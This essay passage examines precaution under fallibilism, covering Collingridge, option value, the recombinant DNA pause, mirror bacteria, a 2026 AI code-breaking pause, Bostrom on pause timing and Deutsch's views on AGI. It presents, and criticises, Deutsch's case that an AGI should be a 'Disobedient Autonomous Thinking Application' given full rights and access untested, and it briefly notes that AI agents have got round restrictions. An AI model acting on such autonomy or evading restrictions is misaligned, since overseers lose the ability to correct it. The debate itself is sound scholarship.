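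Restrictions meant to prevent disabling errors are the hardest to keep correctable. The simplest way to test a ban is to let someone else go ahead with the banned activity, but the ban has to prevent that if the activity might kill everyone. People can then learn only from theory and contained experiments, as physicists did before the Trinity test when they calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air. They had a good theory of the reaction they feared. Without such a theory, a mistaken ban might last a very long time, and a fallibilist who supports a ban has to count that risk against it.

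## Small reversible steps and deliberate pauses

A ban is only one kind of precaution. People can also proceed in small steps they can reverse, or pause to learn more. A fallibilist can do either without first proving that anything is safe. But small steps protect people only if each one can do only a little harm, and a pause helps only if somebody learns something during it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

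David Collingridge argued for reversible steps in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), starting from a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change or stop it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Leaded petrol is a good example, since manufacturers could have dropped it far more easily in 1925 than fifty years later.

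Collingridge, like Popper, thought error unavoidable, and he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He also rejected the view that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost.

An electricity company, for example, might build ten small power stations one after another or a single large one. If demand turns out lower than expected, it can stop after the third small station, whereas the large one is useless until it is finished. The small stations may cost more per unit of electricity, but Collingridge thought such flexibility was often worth paying for. He found long lead times, heavy capital spending and other signs of inflexibility in nuclear power, the US space shuttle and large irrigation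 schemes.

Collingridge also noticed that some mistakes stay hidden. Energy planners who fear a shortage forecast generous growth in demand and build for it. Consumers then use the extra supply, so the forecast appears to have been right. He called this the hedging circle.

Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge but doubt that gradual change is fast enough for a problem like climate change. His advice to avoid decisions that can't be made gradually also doesn't account for the permanent harm that waiting may do. A government can end a delay over gene drives at any time, so the delay has a low control cost, but it cannot bring back the children who died of malaria in the meantime. Someone who judged policies only by how easily they can be reversed would nearly always choose delay. People also need to compare what they lose by waiting with what they might learn.

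### What an open choice is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out that comparison for choices such as whether to build on wilderness. No one can restore the wilderness after building on it, but someone who waits can still build later, knowing more. The three economists showed that this is a reason to wait even for a person who is indifferent to risk. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

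Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of doing irreversible harm of 300. Starting now instead of later adds 20 in either case. People who learn in time that it is harmful don't use it and get 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | $20 + 0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300$ | 40 |
| Wait and learn the truth | $0.8 \times 100$ | 80 |
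| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300$ | 20 |
| Run a one-tenth pilot that reveals the truth | $2 + 0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 30$ | 76 |
| Run the same pilot when the harm does not shrink with scale | $2 + 0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300$ | 22 |

Waiting gives up the 20 but, if people learn the truth, avoids an expected loss of 60. If the chance of learning it is $q$, waiting is worth $20 + 60q$, which is more than 40 when $q$ exceeds one third. But if starting now added more than 60 rather than 20, going ahead would be better than waiting even if people were certain to learn the truth. Okumu could argue that malaria is such a case, because it kills so many people each year.

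The pilot is worth almost as much as the informative wait, and far more than a wait that teaches nothing. So if only real use can reveal the danger, a small trial is by far the best choice. But if a small trial can do the full harm, as the release of a few gene-drive mosquitoes might, the pilot is worth less than going ahead at once, because it carries the full risk but brings only a tenth of the early gain. This is a reason to find another way to learn rather than to go ahead at once, which would be worth nothing if the harm were 500 instead of 300.

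Deutsch would object that nobody can know the 20%. But the order of the choices depends at least as much on whether waiting would teach people anything and whether a smaller trial would do less harm, and people can investigate both without putting a probability on disaster. The comparison in the table also holds only if someone can still use the pilot's result, which no one could after a disabling error.

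### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists have since asked how quickly a society should adopt a risky technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

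In their example, which they base on AI, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is to be one, arrives after 20 years on average. After $t$ quiet years the chance is

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-t/20}}{0.2\,e^{-t/20} + 0.8},$$

which is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy lets the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses few of them.

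These long delays result partly from how the example is set up. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users would gain almost nothing. The paper's formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case. We can infer little from this example about a technology that is already much better than what it replaces.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too early if they don't bear all the damage. One of their remedies is a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm may adopt freely while the others wait until a set date.

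Their case for delay depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms come to light only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. One period of use is then worth $1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.2$ on average, so people should not start if they could learn nothing. But if full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can stop if it is, the second period is worth 0.7 on average and the two periods together are worth 0.5. If they cannot stop, the two periods together are worth −0.4.

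Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, most clearly when adoption can be reversed. When it cannot, someone optimistic about the technology should slow down, while someone slightly pessimistic may still do best to start on a limited scale. Gans adds that laboratory tests work well for finding direct effects, such as those of a drug, but cannot show how the public will change its behaviour in response to a new social media algorithm. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because each gives reasonable advice for a different kind of danger.

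### Deutsch on which knowledge comes first

Deutsch rejects models of this kind, but he came close to their conclusion when he told Patel that safer laboratories might have to come before gain-of-function research. He said that believing in open-ended science "wouldn't allow us to say 'let's stop it'". But he compared work on laboratory security to making hoses less leaky before running a chemical experiment, and regarded it as part of the same experiment. He called deciding "which knowledge we need to discover first" a "problem of scheduling".

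He agreed only "in principle" to a halt until laboratories met a standard, partly because the right standard depends on the experiment. He also admitted he didn't know how these laboratories work. He thought the most likely leak was an infected worker walking out of the front door, in which case the next thing to improve might be a laboratory's culture.

To a biologist who has to wait five years for safer laboratories, scheduling will feel much like a ban. Under a schedule, however, it is clear what people must find out before the work resumes, and somebody is responsible for finding it out. Deutsch therefore accepts precautionary restraint when it is a step in an inquiry. He did not say who should set the order of the work, and biologists eager to run an experiment may not be the best judges of whether it should wait.

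### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists once paused their own work in this way, after learning in the early 1970s to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments until an international meeting had discussed the risks. These included some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

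About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need tightly contained laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants advised against a few experiments even with these precautions. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules in 1976.

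Biologists then tested the danger by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus alone. The institutes began to relax the rules at the end of the decade, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments.

The precautions did delay some work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it and campaigned against the rules.

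No epidemic followed from this research, but that doesn't show that Watson was right or that the pause prevented a disaster. In 1974 nobody knew how dangerous the bacteria would be, and pausing a few kinds of experiment for seven months was a small sacrifice for time to consider the danger.

The episode does show that people can lift a restriction when the evidence changes, at least in favourable conditions. In this case, the letter named specific experiments and called for a meeting, and the researchers depended heavily on public grants and were eager to start again. They could also study the danger in a sealed room. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that people have had more trouble managing risks from capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

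### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to hold back much earlier, before anyone knows how to make the organism that worries them, a mirror bacterium. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise molecules largely by their shape. The viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not infect it either.

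The scientists asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought building one would take at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that work.

The case for waiting is strong for mirror bacteria. A single escaped cell could multiply, so a small trial might do as much harm as a large one. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, but someone else could later remove that safeguard. People also lose little by waiting. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The call to hold back still allows biologists to test how immune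 cells respond to mirror molecules, so its supporters could find out that they were wrong. The call would be easier to correct if they had said which results would count as compelling.

It is harder to decide how far short of a mirror organism research should stop. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, would help people manufacture mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Biologists disagree about whether to build one. Stopping is fairly easy now because few careers or companies depend on the work, but that may not be true in ten years.

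### Artificial intelligence and cryptography

In late 2026 the US government asked AI companies to pause a different sort of research. Encryption protects payments and messages with mathematical puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. People trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, which is what Popper meant by corroboration. According to the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some newer puzzles, which are not in general use today and which cryptographers had designed to withstand quantum computers.

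VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared China might steal the results.

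VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused, but Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that all three had. According to Reuters, Anthropic had held off on such work since October, and Google had nearly stopped its own in November. Reuters also reported that the NSA might require security clearances for such work and a first look at the findings.

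The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing down. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argued that attacks on codes eventually make them stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She wanted researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing, but she urged organisations to prepare faster and adopt adaptable defences.

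Goldwasser's argument is stronger here than it would be for mirror life, because a weakness in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, while a mirror bacterium will exist only if someone builds one. The timing also supports her, since many organisations are about to move to the newer codes, and Collingridge would say that a flaw is easiest to correct if it is found before they switch. Her adaptable defences are close to what he recommended, since an organisation that can replace one code with another has a low control cost.

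However, publishing an attack can do irreversible harm. A spy agency that has stored other people's encrypted messages could read them as soon as it learned how, and no later upgrade would protect them. It would be sensible to keep looking for weaknesses, replace the weak codes, and then publish the details. But an unpublished attack can be stolen, so the officials' fear applies to finding an attack as well as publishing it. The case for a pause depends on how far behind other countries are and whether the companies can keep a secret.

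Outsiders can hardly judge either, because so much of the arrangement is secret. VandeHei compares it to a "secret regulatory regime". interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced AI models. The officials may have had good reasons, but independent cryptographers cannot find mistakes in reasons they have never seen.

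### How pauses fail

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several apply to pauses in general.

Bostrom suggests that a pause could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it. Each time the pause is due to expire, the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer extending it a little, and by the next date a new group with the same preference may have replaced them. The recombinant DNA pause avoided this largely because the scientists who called for it wanted to get back to work. Nobody has a comparable reason to end the restraint on mirror bacteria, so if it is a mistake, it could last much longer.

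A pause may also teach people nothing. Bostrom says that if it comes too early, they may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. A pause can also leave people less prepared. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody builds larger AI systems, capability may jump suddenly when the pause ends, and people will have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

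Goldwasser objects that a pause favours those who ignore it, and Bostrom adds that the work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. This problem is more serious when a cheat has more to gain. A country that secretly built a mirror bacterium would gain little, because it would endanger its own people along with everyone else, although a murderous individual might not care. A country that secretly learned to break codes could read its rivals' messages. A voluntary pause is therefore much more likely to hold for mirror life than for cryptography.

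Bostrom compares three kinds of AI pause. A leading developer might use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but at present any lead is only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, and so could outlive its purpose. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent because, if strictly enforced, it would leave nowhere for the work to continue. Its enforcers might also acquire dangerous powers. Longer and more complete pauses may give more protection, but they are harder to correct.

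### Bostrom on when to pause

Bostrom's paper is mainly about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He defines neither this term nor AGI exactly. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die anyway without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing diseases and ageing. Under these assumptions, launching would give people more expected years of life than never launching, even at a 97% risk of killing everyone.

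When people can wait for safety research, the answer is less extreme. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. In the simplest version of the model, people should wait about nine years and then launch at a risk of about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, they should wait only about eight months. Further delay would reduce the risk, but too many people would die of other causes in the meantime.

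Bostrom argues that a pause is most useful once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself rather than only its precursors. He expects a burst of progress on safety that slows down after a year or so. He recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also replaces a fixed launch date with a policy that depends on test results, so the launch comes sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. A fallibilist should welcome both ideas, because they make the length of the pause depend on what people learn.

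Bostrom accepts high risks, but his calculation counts only the interests of people already alive, so extinction is no worse in it than the separate early deaths of everyone now living. It gives no weight to later generations or to the end of error correction. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, which "might never get done". A reply under that post, apparently also his, adds that he would not argue that the paper's stance is the correct one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and calls that position abhorrent. Whatever its merits as advice to people now alive, the paper cannot justify risking a disabling error, because it leaves out most of what such an error would destroy.

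The advice to pause late also depends on a finished system being safe to keep in a laboratory while researchers test it. Assuming this of a mirror bacterium would be reckless, because one careless worker could let it out. Even if an AI system stayed contained, its developers would by then have spent enormous sums on it and have competitors only months behind, so they would find it harder than ever to wait, despite understanding the danger better than before.

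## The claim that general intelligence awaits a breakthrough in creativity

Bostrom's advice about when to pause assumes that AI companies are getting closer to AGI, but Deutsch thinks they are not. He expects people to create AGI one day, but only after somebody works out how minds create explanations, and he sees little point in studying its safety before then. He uses "AGI" to mean a program that can create explanations and is therefore a person. Most people use the term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and a system might do that without being an AGI in Deutsch's sense.

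### A program nobody knows how to write

Deutsch starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In the 1980s he proved that, if quantum theory is true, a universal quantum computer can simulate any physical object. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does, whether it ran on silicon or living cells. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker doubted that such a program would necessarily feel anything. Deutsch replied that feelings must be part of the computation, because there is nothing else in the brain that they could be.

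On this view, the hardware for general intelligence already exists, but the program does not. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. He argues that statistical methods can choose among guesses somebody has already made but cannot produce a new one. In a 2012 essay, he wrote that the search for AGI had made no progress whatever in six decades. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, disputed this, citing advances in neural networks and probabilistic models.

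Deutsch has not changed his mind since chatbots arrived. In a 2025 interview on Sana's podcast *Strange Loop*, he said that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, were going in a great direction, but "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He thinks they have roughly doubled his writing speed. He is waiting for a book or paper that explains what general intelligence is, rather than for an impressive machine.

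Deutsch calls people universal explainers because he believes they can in principle understand anything that any other being can. Patel objected in *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022) that this idea "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". In an interview with Deutsch, Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and leaps at a door handle, as if testing a theory about doors. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes supply a sophisticated program for coping with new surroundings, but no animal sits around a campfire telling a story about the wolf that almost ate it.

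Patel also asked whether the fifth or more of American adults who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that those without brain damage could in principle, if they first absorbed the culture that physicists take for granted. He cited relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

Nobody can settle this without a theory of creativity, but even if Deutsch is right, universality implies less than it seems to. He told Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is also a universal computer, and Pinker pointed out that it would be poor at running video games. Two minds might eventually be able to think all the same thoughts even if one thinks a thousand times faster.

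### Creativity against obedience

Deutsch concludes that an AGI could not be an obedient tool. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing designed the first in 1948 has confined the search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. But a person can decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or refuse to play at all. Deutsch says researchers should aim for what he calls a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

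He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will need. If engineers in 1900 had built a machine to find a plentiful source of electricity but made it incapable of thinking about uranium, it could never have invented nuclear power. A program meant to solve hard problems must therefore be free to consider any idea.

Pinker accepted this for knowledge but asked why it should hold for goals, since a machine could look for a new cure without wanting to run its own life. Deutsch replied that a creative system always has to choose between conflicting goals, such as improving steam engines or trying solar power, so it needs values it can change.

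That reply works better for intermediate goals than for ultimate ones. A doctor can consider every known chemical, and change her mind about which to test, without reconsidering whether to poison her patients. Häggström (2022) likewise says that an aligned AGI, one whose goals fit people's, could still think anything a human could. He thinks Deutsch is "seduced by his own abstractions" and forgets more down-to-earth issues.

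Deutsch could answer that the doctor is able to reconsider but refuses for reasons of her own. But then nobody can guarantee what an AGI will come to want, and Deutsch himself says that nobody can prove, from an AGI's initial state, what it won't eventually think. This counts against proof as a method of making AGI safe, but it is hardly a reason to worry less about AGI.

### The starship comparison

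Walker asked Deutsch about Aschenbrenner's estimate that there are some 300 AI researchers for every AGI safety researcher. Deutsch said that an AGI safety researcher is at present a bit like a starship safety researcher, since nobody knows what technology starships will use and so nobody can know what might go wrong with them. He regards the safety of ordinary AI as a duller matter, like deciding how much safer than human drivers driverless cars must be before people will accept them.

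Deutsch argues that AGIs would be people, so forcing them to compute for us would be slavery, and he thinks a slave revolt is the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe. He writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". His remedy is to give them full human rights and membership of human culture. He wants people to change their laws, including those on education, before they create an AGI. He also writes that if someone managed to evolve AGIs from simpler programs in a virtual world, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because of the suffering along the way.

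These are precautions, and Deutsch recommends them long before he expects anyone to have a design. He infers them from properties he thinks any AGI must have. Safety researchers can reason the same way from other general properties, such as how easily a program can be copied. In Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files III*, he said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. That is fair, but it applies equally to his own claim that full rights will prevent a disaster.

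Starships would also give people more warning than an AGI would. Someone who discovered how to build a starship would still have to build it, probably over decades. On Deutsch's account, an AGI is a program, and warehouses full of universal computers already exist. If those computers have enough speed and memory, somebody could run an AGI soon after learning how to write one, and people who had put off thinking about safety until then might have only months to do it.

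General intelligence may arrive before a theory of creativity. Evolution produced human creativity without a theory of it, and The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* quotes a reader who expects the same of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The reader says that enough of this training will select for creativity and agency. Deutsch, by contrast, thinks that developers will have to stop training programs towards a testable objective.

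Deutsch's own account of human origins makes this claim harder to accept. He believes that creativity evolved because it helped early people copy one another's complicated behaviour, which they could do only by guessing what the behaviour was for. For hundreds of thousands of years, they rarely used it to invent anything. On this account, selection for imitation produced a general ability to create explanations. Language models also begin by learning to imitate people, so it is hard for Deutsch to rule out that they will become creative, though the comparison doesn't show that they will.

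### Altman's test

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to Deutsch. Suppose a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the theory physicists hope will reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and could tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that", as quoted by Windows Central. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

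The story matters to Deutsch because he thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". On this view, when a system turns a prompt into output, the person who wrote the prompt has done the most important part of the work.

A machine could, however, make up its story. Language models are trained on thousands of scientists' accounts of their discoveries and could write a believable one whatever had happened inside them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. The magazine mentions a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do mathematics. The horse, Clever Hans, was responding to small movements its questioners unknowingly made.

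By accepting the test, Deutsch also conceded that an AGI might arrive without the advance warning he expects. GPT-8 might pass the test before anyone has published a theory of general intelligence, and people would then learn that they had built an AGI only after it existed.

### The mathematics of 2026

No AI has yet worked out quantum gravity, but the mathematics of 2026 provides a partial test of this claim. In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a long-standing problem about the equations of fluid motion. Soon afterwards the company released more than 300 mathematical results at once.

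The physicist Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls both events an achievement, "full stop", but doubts that superintelligence is near. He notes that people gave the machines the problems and the history of earlier work on them, and the machines found proofs or other ways of establishing the results. Mathematics also follows formal rules, as chess does, whereas the other sciences depend on experiments in a messy physical world.

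Deutsch cannot use the comparison with chess so easily, because he told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology, and that only the subject matter differs. He could instead say that a famous conjecture comes with a fixed goal, because a proof checker will accept or reject the answer, and that creative work has no such goal. On that view, the results meet some of his criteria but not others.

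| Deutsch's criterion | The mathematical results of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solve a deep problem that had defeated people | Met |
| Create a new explanation | Disputed, since a proof need not explain much |
| Choose the problem and say why | Not met where people assigned the problems |
| Be able to refuse, or pursue something else | Not tested |
| Follow from a published theory of general intelligence | Not met |

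Deutsch knows from his own field that a proof can leave people without an explanation. He said on *Strange Loop* that he can prove line by line that Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, works, but has no intuition of *why*. Leading mathematicians made a similar complaint in an open letter that Frank quotes, calling solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. But many human proofs also fail to explain why their results are true, and nobody concludes that the people who found them weren't thinking.

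### Capability without personhood

If Deutsch decides that the proofs were creative, then AI has come much closer to AGI without the theory he was waiting for, and the starship comparison fails. If he decides that they were not creative, then machines can do what mathematicians had long been unable to do, even without creativity. A lack of creativity then does not guarantee that a machine will be weak at other difficult things, including dangerous ones such as breaking into computer networks.

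Patel had raised this worry in 2022 by imagining a program that learned from financial history how to make a trillion dollars. Deutsch replied that most economic value comes from new ideas, and that no program short of an AGI could have thought of the smartphone. If a trading program did make a fortune, he said, the valuable thing would be its inventor's idea. But even if the inventor deserves the credit, the program would still have made the trillion dollars.

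Letting people choose the problems does little to make AI safe if some of those people want to do harm. Deutsch likewise writes that all existential dangers from the growth of knowledge now come from "weapons in the hands of the enemies of civilization". A very capable and perfectly obedient AI could be such a weapon. AI could also cause harm that nobody intended, since current AI agents have already got round restrictions while doing ordinary tasks.

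He accepts safety standards for ordinary AI and compares them to standards for driverless cars. But the accidents he has in mind kill a few people at a time and leave engineers able to improve the next model. He recalls that the first public demonstration of a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament. Railways survived that mistake and improved. The comparison is much less reassuring if an AI could help someone make a disabling error, for instance by designing an epidemic.

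The argument that precaution is premature because there is no AGI yet therefore holds only for dangers that an AGI alone could pose. The absence of AGI is a good reason to doubt a safety measure that assumes today's chatbots have wishes of their own, but not to ignore what people can do with those chatbots.

### A date nobody can forecast

Deutsch told Walker that he saw no sign of AGI and guessed that it would not arrive for "a very long time yet". By his own rules, this can only be a guess, because the breakthrough he is waiting for is future knowledge. If nobody can predict what it will be, its timing is unpredictable too.

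Forecasters have a mixed record with AI:

- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of computer hacking, it was 20 percentage points too low.
- The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

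Deutsch could say that these failures support him, since they show how badly people foresee the growth of knowledge. Epoch AI's figures also concern test scores, which don't necessarily measure creativity. But the worst error among these forecasts was an underestimate of a dangerous skill, hacking, and someone who had postponed precautions against it until the forecasts looked alarming might have acted too late.

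An unknown date doesn't justify acting as though AGI were about to arrive, either. The uncertainty matters most for safeguards that take a long time to prepare. If working out the legal status of an AGI takes ten years but few resources, people have good reason to start before they know whether they have ten years. Halting useful AI needs a stronger case, because people would lose a great deal if the breakthrough turned out to be a century away.

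### Copies, speed and slow experiments

Deutsch reassures people who fear AGIs by saying that society is already very good at raising new people. He told Walker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That would be about 80 people in a world of eight billion.

The comparison depends on children differing from one another. Suppose the same rate, one in 100 million, held for a billion AGIs. If each had its own character, about ten would be dangerous, but if all were copies of one program, there would be a one in 100 million chance that all of them were dangerous at the start. The expected number is ten either way, but society could cope with ten dangerous AGIs far more easily than with a billion. Nobody knows whether a rate that comes from raising human children applies to programs at all.

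Deutsch replies that copying would be expensive and mostly pointless. An AGI would own the computer it ran on, and a copy would need half of that computer or another one. Exact copies would also compete for the same job. When the *Strange Loop* hosts suggested a billion intelligences at Deutsch's own level, he said that two might be an advantage, because people are valuable for their differences. This is a reasonable account of what copies could earn, but a much weaker guide to how dangerous they would be, since each identical copy could do separate harm. It also depends on AGIs owning their hardware. A company that treated an AGI as its property could make as many copies as its data centres would hold, and Deutsch expects that situation to end in revolt.

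Deutsch answered the worry about speed by telling Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. A desktop computer already helps Deutsch work faster, but it doesn't let him think at anything close to the computer's speed. His reply shows that the problem is soluble in principle. To be safe, people would need the solution by the time fast AGIs existed, and a program can move to a faster chip much more easily than a brain can.

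Deutsch has a better reply in the slowness of experiments. An AGI that wanted to improve its own hardware would have to do science, and an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite must wait three years, however quickly she thinks. If a project takes $K$ years of thinking and $E$ years of waiting for experiments, and thinking becomes $s$ times faster, the project takes

$$T = E + \frac{K}{s}.$$

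If a project takes three years of thinking and three years of experiments, thinking ten times as fast shortens it from 6 years to 3.3, and even faster thinking cannot bring it below 3. This is a good reason to doubt that an AGI could work through every science in a week. But Deutsch grants that pure mathematics has no such limit. Six years of mathematical work would take about seven months at ten times the speed. Much of code-breaking and hacking would speed up in the same way, because an attacker can run most of the tests on a computer.

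### Whether AGIs would share our values

Deutsch expects that AGIs who grew up in an open society would mostly be decent. Adams (2026) was puzzled by Deutsch's belief that AGIs would be no more dangerous than people, and interviewed him about it in *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. They discussed whether an AGI's values would converge with human ones and whether its starting values would matter. They also discussed Hitler in connection with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal.

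Some of Deutsch's followers reject that thesis. They argue that moral progress depends on better explanations, just as scientific progress does, so a mind that could master physics should also understand why murder is wrong, and why killing the people it might work with would hold back its own progress. They think the danger would come from confining such a mind.

Deutsch's own account of prehistory implies that the ability to understand anything doesn't bring good values with it, at least not soon. He writes that early people had the full mental potential of modern ones but were "monstrously inhuman" in the content of their thoughts, and that they stayed that way for thousands of centuries. People had to discover good values, and each generation has to learn them again. An AGI might learn them much faster, but it could do a great deal of harm first.

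For this reason, much depends on how people would bring up an AGI, and Deutsch would give them very little control. He expects that any testing during its creation risks being counterproductive or even immoral, as he thinks it is in the education of children. He would also give the AGI rights and property from the start. This is strange advice from a follower of Popper, because it asks people to take a very large step without one of their main ways of finding mistakes.

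Naval raised a similar objection with Deutsch about children, arguing that some acts are irreversible and that a parent may have to use force to stop a child from taking a drug such as fentanyl. Deutsch replied that society already uses force to keep children from drugs and that many take them anyway. He said that anyone who objects to treating children as full people needs a further theory that doing so would make such problems worse. He is right that force often fails, but this doesn't show that fewer children would come to harm without it.

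The objection is more serious for an AGI, because it might be able to act on its ideas from its first day. A child takes years to grow strong, so parents and teachers usually notice dangerous ideas before the child can do much about them. People could respect an AGI as a person and still give it money, computers and network access in stages, as they learned whether they could trust it. Deutsch might call this a form of captivity. If he is right that an AGI would be a person, the delay might wrong it, but people could apologise and lift the restrictions, whereas they might never be able to take back full access granted by mistake.

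## Trial and error in AI development

Deutsch would free an AGI on its first day, but AI companies work more like Popper's piecemeal reformers. The companies test each system, release it with limits, and repair faults as they find them. This approach can keep people safe only if weaker systems show the faults that would matter in stronger ones and developers repair those faults before the stronger systems arrive.

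### The case for staged release

Under staged release, a developer first lets people use a system where mistakes do little harm, and extends its use as it proves reliable. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) explains that OpenAI wants to learn from real use because laboratory testing misses some "unknown unknowns" that arise only when a great many people use a system for their own purposes. Sheahan describes having AI models search real conversations for user responses that suggest something has gone wrong.

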